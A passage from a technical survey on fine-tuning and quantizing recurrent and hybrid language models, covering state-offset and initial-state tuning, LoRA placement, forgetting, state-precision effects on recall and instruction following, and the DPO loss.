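Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. A common-sense benchmark mostly requires a pretrained model to choose among answers it can already evaluate, and a small change to the state may be enough for that. Writing a correct database query, however, requires precise use of the question and the database's structure. Prefixes sometimes work on recurrent models, but they are a risky default.

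### Adding to the state at every step

Since the effect of an initial state fades, a natural remedy is to renew it. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, add a trained vector h′ each time the layer reads its state:

yₜ = Cₜ(hₜ + h′)

The vector in state-offset tuning does not enter the recurrence, so it neither fades nor builds up. On Spider with the 1.4B Mamba, prefix tuning scored 39.7, initial-state tuning 51.8 and state-offset tuning 57.4. On GLUE with the 130M model, the scores were 68.6, 77.4 and 78.5 in the same order. However, state-offset tuning adds a little computation at every token.

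Kang and colleagues report that their method, state-offset tuning, beats LoRA on most datasets, but they compared only methods that train the SSM module. In that comparison, LoRA scored 78.3 on GLUE and 56.3 on Spider. LoRA scores higher when applied to the projections: in Galim and colleagues' experiments, it reached 81.2 on GLUE with the input projection and 61.8 on Spider with the output projection. State-offset tuning is therefore a good way to train the state, but a developer who can adapt the projections has less reason to use it.

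Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and LoRA results can vary considerably between papers. Their paper and Galim and colleagues' paper, which share several authors, both report Spider scores for the 1.3B Mamba-2 with LoRA applied to the SSM module. The score was 54.1 in Galim and colleagues' paper and 45.4 in Kang and colleagues', which used a larger adapter. This difference of almost nine points is larger than most of the gaps between methods.

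### Training the initial state of a hybrid

In these tests on pure models, initial-state tuning did better than prefixes but worse than well-placed LoRA. Young found the opposite on a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, and the procedure was as follows:

1. The untuned Qwen3.5-4B writes solutions to the first 80 problems. Young runs the tests and keeps at most one correct solution per problem, about 48 in all.
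2. Each of the model's 24 recurrent layers gets a trainable matrix the size of its state, with every entry set to zero. Together the matrices have 12.6 million entries, or 0.3% of the model's size.
3. The model reads a problem with these matrices, multiplied by 0.07, as its initial state. It then predicts the stored solution token by token. The loss counts only errors on the solution, plus a penalty that keeps the matrices small.
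4. Gradient descent adjusts the matrices while all the weights stay frozen. This takes about three minutes on one graphics card.
5. For later use, the model loads the matrices from a file of about 48 MB. Generation costs the same as before.

The remaining 84 problems were the test set. The table gives the percentage solved on the first attempt, averaged over ten training runs for Qwen and three for Falcon-H1-7B, a parallel hybrid with Mamba-2.

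| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Falcon-H1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| LoRA | 61.5 | 71.4 |
| Initial-state tuning | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| State-offset tuning | 74.8 | – |

On Qwen, initial-state tuning raised the number of solved problems from 41 to about 61, while LoRA raised it to about 52. Results from initial-state tuning also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points against 5.1 for LoRA. But all the runs used the same 84 problems, so the small variation does not show how well the gain would hold on other problems.

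On Falcon, the two methods tied after the scaling factor was raised from 0.07, the value used for Qwen, to 0.65. At 0.07, the gain was only 8.3 points. The method works on both hybrids but needs different settings for each.

### What the training changed

The gain is surprisingly large for so few examples, all of which the model had written itself. Training on just ten solutions still produced an average gain of 25 points, though results varied more between runs. The model therefore can't have learned much about programming. More likely, training made it more reliable at what it could already do.

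Part of the improvement may come from the format of the answers. In one run, Young examined 27 problems that the model solved only after tuning. In 23 of them, the new answer differed from the old one at the first character. HumanEval runs whatever the model writes as a program, so an answer that opens with a sentence of explanation or the wrong indentation can fail even if its code is right. Correcting such an opening would change the first character.

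Young also switched off the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it normally writes before an answer. The untuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 then scored 32.1%, well below the 4B model, which Young attributes to the missing reasoning. Tuning raised the 9B model's score to 76.1%. Because the larger model started lower, its 44-point gain probably came from recovering an ability that the test conditions had suppressed.

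Results on other tasks also fit this reading. Scores rose by 4.8 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 2.8 on GSM8K, another mathematics benchmark, but did not change on Spider, which tests writing database queries. Young's explanation is that the initial state steers the start of an answer, and database queries nearly all start the same way. A change of format would also produce this pattern. Rescoring the untuned answers after cleaning up their format would distinguish between the two explanations.

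When Young allowed ten attempts per problem, the untuned model solved 69.4%, the LoRA model 66.7% and the model with the tuned state 88.5%. Tuning the state therefore did more than make the model give its usual best answer more consistently. Better formatting could still explain the gain, because a systematic formatting error can spoil all ten attempts.

Young also measured how much the tuned state changed the model's predictions as it read a problem. The effect shrank roughly exponentially, as expected from the factor Āᵗ, and had fallen to 0.03% by the end of the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the changes at the first character, since the prediction at the problem's last token determines how the answer begins. Young suggests that the slight remaining bias was enough to change which opening the model chose. That requires the model to have been almost undecided between two openings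 on most of these problems.

### How strong the LoRA baseline was

On Qwen, Young applied LoRA only to the eight attention layers, leaving the 24 recurrent layers and all the feed-forward layers unchanged. On Falcon, LoRA also covered the input projection of the Mamba-2 path in every layer, and it matched initial-state tuning. Initial-state tuning may therefore have beaten LoRA on Qwen because of the layers LoRA left out, rather than because training states works better than training weights.

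LoRA also trained fewer parameters on Qwen, 4.7 million compared with 12.6 million. When Young enlarged the adapters to match, LoRA scored an average of 15.5 points below the untuned model. Young trained the larger adapters with the same learning rate and number of steps as the smaller ones, but they may have needed a lower rate or fewer steps.

As a control, Young applied prefix tuning to Qwen2.5-3B, a pure Transformer. With so little data, prefix tuning lowered the score in all nine runs, by 13.9 points on average. This is only weak evidence that recurrence explains the success on Qwen3.5, because the two tests differ in both model and method.

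Young proposes that initial-state tuning needs full state matrices like those of Gated DeltaNet, which the original Mamba lacks. Kang and colleagues had already tried the method on Mamba-2, which also has matrix states. Initial-state tuning scored 54.3 on Spider with the 1.3B Mamba-2, ten points below what Galim and colleagues got with LoRA on all layers, so matrix states alone do not make the method better than LoRA. The amount of data could matter more. Spider has almost 7,000 training examples, whereas with 48 examples, a method that can change the model only a little is less likely to overfit.

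### Where to put LoRA in a hybrid

A developer fine-tuning a hybrid has to choose whether to train its attention, recurrent or feed-forward layers. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares six LoRA placements on two small hybrids, the sequential Qwen3.5-0.8B and the parallel Falcon-H1-0.5B. The team trained both models on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and tested them on other GSM8K problems.

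| Parts with LoRA | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29.7 | 38.3 |
| Attention | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| Feed-forward | 38.3 | 50.8 |
| Recurrent | 14.8 | 46.9 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 14.8 | 49.2 |
| Recurrent and feed-forward | 20.3 | 50.8 |
| All | 37.5 | 50.4 |

Training only the recurrent layers lowered Qwen's score by 14.8 points and raised Falcon's by 8.6. Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to layout, since Qwen is a sequential hybrid and Falcon a parallel one. They argue that in a sequential hybrid, changing the recurrent layers disrupts every later layer that depends on their output, whereas in a parallel hybrid, attention receives the same input as the recurrent path and is not disrupted. They recommend adapting only attention and leaving the recurrent layers of sequential hybrids unchanged.

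Their own results make this explanation doubtful. On Qwen, applying LoRA only to the attention and feed-forward layers lowered the score just as far, to 14.8, even though the recurrent layers were frozen. Applying LoRA to all layers, including the recurrent ones, raised the score by 7.8 points. So whether the recurrent layers have adapters does not predict the collapse. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the frozen recurrent layers could not accommodate the changes to the attention and feed-forward layers, but they did not test this.

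The argument about layout also applies only within a single block. In a parallel hybrid, both paths of each block take the previous block's combined output as input, so a change to the recurrent path still affects the attention paths of all later blocks. The two models differ in layout, recurrent design, developer and pretraining data, and any of these could explain the contrast.

The tests used only 128 to 256 GSM8K questions, so each score has a standard error of three to four points. Chance in the selection of questions could easily explain the 2.3-point lead of training attention alone over training all layers on Qwen, but not a drop of 14.8 points.

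Each placement was also trained only once, so a single unlucky run could have produced either of the two collapses. Borobia and colleagues argue that the effects are larger than the usual variation between LoRA runs, but Young's experiments suggest otherwise for this model family. With medium-sized adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, nine of ten runs matched the untuned model or beat it by up to 17 points, while the tenth scored 44 points below it.

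A later experiment on the larger Qwen3.5-4B supports the same conclusion. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, trained it to find mentions of given features, such as heated seats, in car advertisements. With LoRA on every linear layer, the model scored 64.54%. Leaving LoRA out of the recurrent layers reduced the trained weights from 30.5 to 21.2 million, and the model scored 64.49%. The difference in scores is smaller than the variation between repeated tests of the same model.

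The version without recurrent adapters trained the attention and feed-forward layers, the combination that had collapsed in the smaller Qwen. Here, both this version and the one that included the recurrent layers worked as well as training everything. Ventirozos and colleagues compared only these two placements, on one split of the data, and their task, extracting a few words from an advertisement, is very different from solving a mathematics problem. Still, the result shows that recurrent adapters do not harm every sequential hybrid. The researchers recommend leaving them out because training then takes fewer resources.

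Attention is not always the best choice when adapting only one type of layer. Galim and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a small Jamba model to turn data into text. The overlap score was 19.7 when they adapted the attention layers, 37.8 for the Mamba layers' input projections and 46.2 for the feed-forward layers. The attention adapters were much smaller than the others, which probably explains some of the gap. The safest approach for a new hybrid is to try several placements, each with more than one seed.

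### What the model forgets

Training on one task can damage performance on others. To test for this in their two hybrids, Borobia and colleagues trained both on 2,000 programming examples or 2,000 general conversations, then tested them on GSM8K, which was not part of this training.

| Parts with LoRA | Qwen, after code | Qwen, after chat | Falcon, after code | Falcon, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
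| None (before training) | 29.7 | 29.7 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Attention | 18.4 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 48.4 |
| Feed-forward | 20.3 | 14.5 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
| Recurrent | 10.2 | 24.2 | 32.0 | 48.8 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 9.8 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
| Recurrent and feed-forward | 22.7 | 16.4 | 35.2 | 47.3 |
| All | 7.8 | 14.1 | 35.9 | 43.0 |

Qwen got worse at mathematics whichever layers were trained, while Falcon improved after training on conversations. Borobia and colleagues conclude that parallel hybrids are more robust and that training only the attention layers protects best against forgetting. For Qwen, however, the choice of layers had no consistent effect. Applying LoRA only to the recurrent layers was almost as good as applying it only to the attention layers after training on conversations, and applying it to the recurrent and feed-forward layers together was best after training on code.

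Scores on MMLU and a science test barely changed in either model. Both tests are multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. The Qwen model may therefore have kept its knowledge but become less likely to work through problems in steps, possibly because of the short answers in the new training data.

*An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that attention-only LoRA caused the most forgetting. In mixture-of-experts models, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. Attention-only LoRA lowered scores by 10.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 7.9 points on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. LoRA on the experts alone lowered them by 3.3 and 3.6 points. The study compares attention with experts, not with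 recurrent layers, so it is only indirect evidence about hybrids.

Young also measured damage more directly, by counting the test problems that went from solved to unsolved. Across ten LoRA runs on Qwen3.5-4B, an average of about seven of the 84 problems did, even though the overall score rose. In one run of initial-state tuning, four did. Initial-state tuning leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can undo it completely by setting the initial state back to zero. A developer can also undo LoRA completely, as long as the adapters are kept separate from the original weights.

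Neither Young nor Borobia and colleagues trained a Transformer the same way and measured how much it forgot, so it is still unknown whether hybrids forget more than Transformers.

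## Numerical precision and quantization

Developers rarely train or run a language model at full precision (FP32), which uses 32 bits per number. Lower-precision formats use fewer bits, which makes rounding errors larger. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits, and BF16 keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. INT8 and INT4 store numbers as 8-bit and 4-bit integers, with a scale that converts them back to real values.

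In a recurrent layer, rounding errors carry over from one token to the next, which is why the official Mamba code came with a warning against training in reduced precision. Whether the errors do harm depends on whether they grow or fade over later tokens.

### When an error fades

Take a state with one number and a fixed decay factor a:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Suppose rounding shifts the state once, by 0.01. After N more tokens, the shift is 0.01·aᴺ. After 500 tokens, it grows to about 1.45 if a = 1.01 and shrinks to about 0.00007 if a = 0.99. In general, the error grows if log a is positive and shrinks if log a is negative.

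For a state with many numbers and an update that changes from token to token, the largest Lyapunov exponent plays the role of log a. It is the long-run average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart:

λ = lim (1/T) log ‖Ā_T ⋯ Ā₂Ā₁‖, as T goes to infinity

Halloran and colleagues proved that λ is at most zero for every Mamba and Mamba-2 layer. Each Āₜ is the diagonal matrix exp(ΔₜA), so the logarithm of their product is the sum of the terms ΔₜA. In Mamba, the entries of A are never positive and the step sizes Δₜ are never negative, so the average of these terms cannot exceed zero. A small error therefore cannot grow exponentially, regardless of the weights or the text.

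The theorem covers a single disturbance inside one layer, so it does not bound the combined effect of a new rounding error at every token. If each token adds an error of up to ε, the total can reach ε/(1 − a), which is 100ε for a = 0.99 and 10,000ε for a = 0.9999. Independent random errors partly cancel, so the typical total for a = 0.9999 is closer to 71ε. The theorem also does not cover errors that spread between layers, where a slightly wrong output from one layer changes the next layer's step sizes.

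The decay that shrinks errors in a layer's state also shrinks the information stored there. With a decay factor of a = 0.99, a stored value of 1 falls to 0.0066 after 500 tokens. An error of 0.01 made when the layer wrote that value shrinks by the same factor, so it is still 1% of the value. To hold an instruction for thousands of tokens, a layer needs decay factors very close to 1, and its rounding errors then last just as long.

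### Fine-tuning in 16 bits

To test stability in practice, Halloran and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models of up to 790 million parameters on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. They first trained all of each model's weights in FP32, then repeated the training in 16-bit formats, with and without LoRA. They did the same with two Transformer families, Pythia and OpenELM. The table gives the average absolute change in MMLU accuracy relative to FP32, in percentage points. The last two columns show the effect of running pretrained models in 16 bits, without fine-tuning.

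| Model | Fine-tuned, FP16 | Fine-tuned, BF16 | Pretrained, FP16 | Pretrained, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pythia | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| OpenELM | 0.54 | 0.33 | – | – |

Mamba deviated least after fine-tuning, but had no such advantage when the pretrained models ran in BF16. The journal version's abstract describes a "stark contrast" with Transformers, which is too strong for average differences of a few tenths of a point.

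MMLU is also an insensitive measure here, because a model scoring near chance can change many of its answers and keep the same score. Even NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Mamba scored close to chance, so these much smaller models probably did too. The training texts had at most 512 tokens, so errors had few steps over which to build up.

The feared breakdown did not occur in the experiment. This is useful in practice because, for the 790M model, 16-bit training with LoRA processed on average 2.15 times as many tokens per second as full-precision training and used 63% less memory per token.

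### Outliers in weights and activations

The simplest way to quantize a group of numbers is to divide them by one step size and round. With 8 bits, the step is the largest absolute value divided by 127. If one number is 127 and all the others are between -0.5 and 0.5, the step is 1 and the others round to zero. Transformers have this problem in their activations, where a few channels have far larger values than the rest.

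Pierro and Abreu (2024), in *Mamba-PTQ*, found the same pattern in Mamba. Outlier channels, which they defined as lying more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean, made up less than 1% of the inputs to the three largest linear layers in a block. Setting these channels to zero lowered average accuracy by 12.6% in the 130M model and 17.5% in the 2.8B model.

Pierro and Abreu then quantized the 1.4B model without treating outliers specially. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing scores 50% on PIQA and WinoGrande. On LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage.

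| Precision | LAMBADA | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 65.0 | 74.2 | 61.4 |
| 8-bit weights | 63.0 | 73.1 | 60.1 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 55.4 | 70.2 | 54.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.0 | 52.4 | 51.0 |

On a fourth benchmark, HellaSwag, rounding only the weights to 8 bits appeared to lower the score by 14 points. Rounding the activations as well lowered it by only one more point, so the 14-point drop may come from a difference in scoring rather than from quantization.

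Several later methods deal with the outliers. MambaQuant (2025) rotates the weights and activations to even out the variance between channels. *SSDi8* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes MambaQuant and Quamba (2025) as methods for the original Mamba that do not transfer directly to Mamba-2. Quamba2 (2025) supports Mamba-2 with 4- or 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

Mamba-2's state space computation is harder to quantize than the projections around it. When Kim and colleagues used 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations in the input projections of a 2.7B model, average accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 63.6%. Also quantizing the state space computation, with one scale for each array of numbers, lowered accuracy to 58.4%, and adding the output projections lowered it to 54.6%. Values differ by up to a factor of five between heads, so a shared scale fits some heads badly. The quantization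 method SSDi8 chooses scales along the dimensions where values differ most and corrects for the average error in each channel. Kim and colleagues report that its accuracy is comparable to FP16 at up to 1.4 times the speed.

These figures show that Mamba has the familiar problem of losing accuracy when quantized, and that familiar methods can reduce the loss. They don't show whether Mamba loses more accuracy than a Transformer of the same size, because none of them is compared with results for a Transformer quantized in the same way.

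### Four-bit computation in Gated DeltaNet

Early 4-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, left the recurrent layers in 8 or 16 bits. Their makers were especially careful with the two small projections that compute the decay α and the write strength β. Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, quantized every linear projection in the model's 64 layers, including these. They used NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 numbers has its own scale, so an outlier reduces the precision of only the other 15 numbers in its block.

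The average over five tests of knowledge, mathematics and code went from 85.6 to 85.1, a difference within the variation between runs. The weights shrank from 50.1 to 17.5 GiB. But perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, worsened from 6.95 to 7.67 on texts of 4,096 tokens. Two versions that kept the recurrent layers at higher precision scored 7.16 and 7.35. They also kept attention in 8 bits, so the comparison does not show which kind of layer benefited from the extra precision.

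To see whether errors accumulate, Kozyrev and Maiboroda ran the recurrence twice on the same text, once with clean inputs and once with the 4-bit errors added. Both runs kept the state in FP32. The two states differed by 13.0% after 256 tokens and by 12.3% after 32,768, with a typical value of 12.6% in between. In another run, they changed the state once, by 1%. The disturbance fell to about a third of its size within 80 to 1,382 tokens, although the decay factors alone would have preserved it for tens of thousands of tokens in some of these layers. It faded faster because, under the delta rule, a write that erases an old value also erases the error in it.

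Precision matters far more in the decay factor, α. Random noise of 0.1% on α produced a typical state error of 22%, while noise of 1% on β changed the state by only 0.4%. A layer with α = 0.999 has a memory of roughly 1/(1 − α) = 1,000 tokens. Lowering α by 0.1% halves that to 500, and raising it by 0.1% extends it to a million.

The 4-bit model avoids this problem because it rounds the projection used to compute α, not α itself. The layer computes α = exp(g), where g is negative and close to zero when the memory is long. Rounding produced an error of about 7.5% in 1 − α, which moves α by only 0.000075 when α is 0.999. Models that compute their decay differently may lack this protection.

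In this model, the loss added by 4-bit computation on ordinary text even shrank with length, from 0.081 nats per token in the first half of a 32K window to 0.011 in the second. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The loss added by rounding the attention cache to 8 bits grew along the window instead.

### Rounding the stored state

Quantizing the state is a separate step that reduces both data movement and memory use. The model has to read and rewrite every state in full for each token it generates, and each conversation needs its own set of states. In Yao, Xu and colleagues' *STEPQuant* (2026), the FP32 states for 70 simultaneous requests to Qwen3.8-27B take up more memory than the model's weights.

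Yao and colleagues write the accumulated error E of a quantized state as

Eₜ = AₜEₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Aₜ is the layer's decay and erasure and εₜ is the new rounding error. They proved that Aₜ never enlarges an error in a Gated DeltaNet layer, provided that keys have at most unit length and α and β lie between 0 and 1. This extends the reassuring half of the Mamba theorem to the delta rule. But εₜ now arrives at every token and affects the whole state, including entries that the current token would have left alone.

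Rounding can also stop a layer from forgetting. Suppose that a state entry is 1 and should decay by 0.1% per token, to 0.999. The nearest BF16 number is 1, so if the layer stores its state in BF16 after every token, the entry never decays and the layer loses the contraction that the theorem relies on. Small additions can disappear in the same way. These errors do not average out, because the rounding cancels the change every time.

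In *When Dynamic Scaling Fails*, Jiang (2026) measured the damage by rounding the states after every token and leaving everything else at normal precision. The models had to recall a made-up fact from earlier in the text. The table gives the share of 12 trials in which they succeeded, by number of tokens processed with a rounded state.

| Model and state | 0 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
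| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 5 bits | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4 bits | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, unquantized | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, 8 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B, 4 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Recall in Qwen3.5 stayed poor even though its attention layers kept their cache at normal precision, presumably because the damaged recurrent layers passed them faulty inputs. Full attention in some layers therefore does not guarantee good recall when other layers introduce errors.

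Part of the damage came from dynamic scaling, a common method that recomputes the step size from the largest current entry. With 4 bits, the step is the largest entry divided by 7. If the largest entry is 7, the step is 1 and an entry of 0.9 rounds to 1. If an error pushes the largest entry to 14, the step doubles to 2 and the 0.9 rounds to 0. Larger steps cause larger errors, which can raise the largest entry further. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the overall size of the state grew from about 17 to several thousand within 2,048 tokens.

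Jiang broke this loop by taking the step size from an unquantized copy of the model running alongside. The state returned to about its normal size, but the added loss fell only from 5.39 to 3.57 nats, so most of it must have another cause. Rounding the state this coarsely was still worse than emptying it altogether, which added 3.05 nats. With 8 bits, the added loss shrank to 0.31 nats, which fits a simple lack of resolution as well as it fits the loss of small updates.

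### Why the two sets of results differ

The findings on 4-bit computation and on low-precision states look contradictory, but the experiments rounded different things.

| What the researchers rounded | How often they rounded the state | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations, 4 bits | Never to low precision | Qwen3.8-27B | Average of 5 tests: 85.6 → 85.1 |
| State, 8 bits | Every token | Qwen3.8-27B | Average of 7 tests: 80.6 → 71.9 |
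| State, 4 bits | Every token | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Recall after 1,024 tokens: 1.00 → 0.08 |
| State, 8 bits, with outliers kept separately | Every 16 tokens | Qwen3.5-9B | AIME: 87.9 → 87.9 |

Jiang attributes the disagreement with Kozyrev and Maiboroda to the fact that Kozyrev and Maiboroda keep the stored state in high precision, so the scale never depends on a corrupted state. The much smaller size of Jiang's models is unlikely to be the explanation, because Yao and colleagues used the same 27B model as Kozyrev and Maiboroda and still lost almost nine points with an 8-bit state. When they combined 4-bit weights with an FP32 state, the average fell by only 1.3 points.

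How often a model rounds its recurrent state affects the loss, separately from the number of bits used. Chen and He (2026), in *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models*, tested a reduced version of the hybrid Kimi-Linear. Plain 4-bit rounding at every token added 0.781 nats to the loss, while plain 2-bit rounding once every 64 tokens added only 0.076. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports that the loss also rises sharply with more frequent rounding in five recurrent designs with 1.3 billion parameters.

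These comparisons largely reconcile the results. A Gated DeltaNet layer tolerates noisy inputs because it continually erases their effects from its state, but it performs poorly when the whole state is coarsely rounded at every step.

### Rounding less often, or more carefully

Pan, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LeapQuant*, developed a method that rounds the state once per window of 16 tokens. Within a window, the procedure is as follows:

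1. The layer keeps the low-precision state from the end of the last window unchanged.
2. It stores the update for each new token in a small buffer at higher precision.
3. It computes every output from the old state and the buffered updates together, which gives the same result as updating the state.
4. After 16 tokens, it adds the buffered updates to the state, rounds the sum and starts again.

LeapQuant also stores the largest patterns in the state separately at higher precision, so that they do not increase the step size. It evens out the remaining values before rounding them. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on AIME, a mathematics competition for which the model writes solutions up to tens of thousands of tokens long.

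| State format | Rounded every token | Rounded every 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 87.9 | – |
| BF16 | 72.1 | 87.8 |
| 8 bits | 7.1 | 82.4 |
| 8 bits, full LeapQuant method | – | 87.9 |

The BF16 result matters most to ordinary users, since few people would regard 16 bits as aggressive compression. It does not contradict the tiny BF16 deviations in Halloran and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Those tests used far shorter texts, and Halloran and colleagues describe mixed precision as disturbing a layer's inputs, step sizes and gradients rather than rounding the stored state after every token.

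Some models are more sensitive to state precision than others. Storing the state in BF16 lowered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's AIME score by less than two points, but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's by almost 16. Results also depend on test conditions. With an 8-bit state rounded at every token, Yao and colleagues measured 38.5% on AIME for Qwen3.5-9B, while Pan and colleagues measured 7.1% or less. Their FP32 scores also differed, at 72.9% and 87.9% respectively.

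Rounding the state at every token can work if more bits go to the parts where errors build up most. When Yao and colleagues rounded the state of Qwen3.8-27B uniformly to 6 bits, heads with longer memories tended to accumulate larger errors (a rank correlation of about 0.80 across 2,304 heads). Their method gives these heads more bits and fits separate scales to the rows and columns of each state. With about 6.4 bits per number, it scored 80.6% on average, the same as FP32, while uniform 6-bit rounding scored 45.0%. Chen and He also assign bits by decay rate, and on the same model they reduced the loss added by 4-bit rounding from 1.47 to 0.015 nats.

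*Low-Bit GDN Recurrent-State Quantization* (2026) combines the two approaches. The layer keeps recent updates in a higher-precision queue but still rounds the older state at every token.

*Hibana* (2026), a system for running AI agents on personal devices, already stores states with LeapQuant's 8-bit method. *Hibana* describes the state in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as 8-bit, but Jiang describes it as FP16 with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that errors average out.

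### Instruction following after quantization

One of the benchmarks Yao and colleagues use, IFBench, directly tests whether answers obey explicit instructions. The table gives scores in percent for five hybrids. The first four columns show results for FP32 or uniform rounding at every token, and the last shows results for STEPQuant with a budget of about 6 bits.

| Model | FP32 | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | STEPQuant, 6 bits |
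|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53.7 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 11.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 38.7 | 41.7 | 37.0 | 34.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.0 | 32.7 | 24.3 | 18.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.7 | 34.7 | 29.3 | 23.7 | 34.0 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 23.0 | 21.3 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 22.9 |

An 8-bit state lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by almost 13 points. Qwen3.6-27B's score rose by three points, which suggests that changes of that size can be noise, so the 8-bit results for the other models are inconclusive. Scores on long reasoning fell more in most cases. With an 8-bit state, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 77.1% to 5.4% on AIME but lost about three points on IFBench.

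Quantizing the weights did much less harm. With 4-bit weights and an FP32 state, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.0% on IFBench and Kimi-Linear 22.8%. All these models are hybrids, and Yao and colleagues did not test a Transformer with a rounded cache, so the results do not show whether a Transformer would have kept more of its ability to follow instructions.

None of these studies tested whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests, and there appear to be no direct tests of this for recurrent or hybrid models. The IFBench results give reason to run such tests, but a model could get somewhat worse at following formatting rules and still refuse as before, or the reverse.

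The main consequence for oversight is that a safety evaluation covers a model at a particular precision. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, keep the state in FP32 by default and offer BF16 as an option. If an operator changes this setting, the weights and the model's name stay the same, but the model may behave differently from the one evaluators tested. The heads with the longest memories accumulate the largest errors. These heads plausibly also carry a system prompt through a long conversation, though nobody has tested this.

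Evaluations also need to be as long as real use. Jiang recorded when a quantized Qwen3.5-0.8B first changed a token that the original model had predicted with high confidence. Under the best 4-bit scheme, this happened in 1 of 30 articles within 512 tokens and in 11 of 30 within 2,048. A test with a single question at the start of a conversation would miss most of these failures. Recall tests can miss them too. With a 4-bit state, the model still found a planted fact, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose almost eightfold.

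Perplexity can also mislead. Kozyrev and Maiboroda found that their serving software had merged two projections and applied the wrong scale to the gates. The fault was as hard to notice as the software problems in Olmo Hybrid's post-training. With this fault, the model scored 80.8% on AIME instead of 86.7%, but its perplexity at 32K tokens was 6.86, better than the unquantized original's 10.35.

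## Instruction tuning and preference training with only the architecture changed

Instruction tuning and DPO both treat the model as a function that gives probabilities to text, so one might expect them to have the same effect on a Transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent model. Neither requires a developer to choose which matrices to adapt, as LoRA does, or a format for the model's state, as quantization does.

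### What the DPO loss uses

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss is

L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ = log π(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x)

Δ⁻ = log π(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy of the starting model. Δ⁺ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and Δ⁻ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β is often 0.1, and a smaller value lets the model move further from its starting point.

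Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the preferred answer names Canberra, and the rejected answer names Sydney. The starting model gives them log-probabilities of −9 and −7, so the wrong answer is more likely. Before the first training step, neither log-probability has changed, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Some steps later, the log-probabilities are −6 and −11. Then Δ⁺ = 3 and Δ⁻ = −4, their difference is 7, and the loss is −log σ(0.7) ≈ 0.40.

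The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The preference loss depends only on these log-probabilities, not on keys, values or states. The instruction-tuning loss is −log π(y|x) for a good answer y. If a hybrid and a Transformer give the same probabilities to the same answers, they have the same loss under either formula.

### Where the architecture can still matter

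The formulas allow a model to lower the loss in different ways. In the example, the log-probabilities could also have gone to −12 and −17. The difference between the changes would again be 7 and the loss 0.40, but both answers would have become less likely, and the lost probability would have gone to answers outside the training pair. Each training step also changes weights that the model uses for every other prompt. Two architectures can therefore learn different things from the same examples, especially when another model wrote those examples.

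Reinforcement learning adds a practical difference because the model has to generate its own answers during training. The time and hardware this takes depend on how much memory each answer uses and how fast the layers run.

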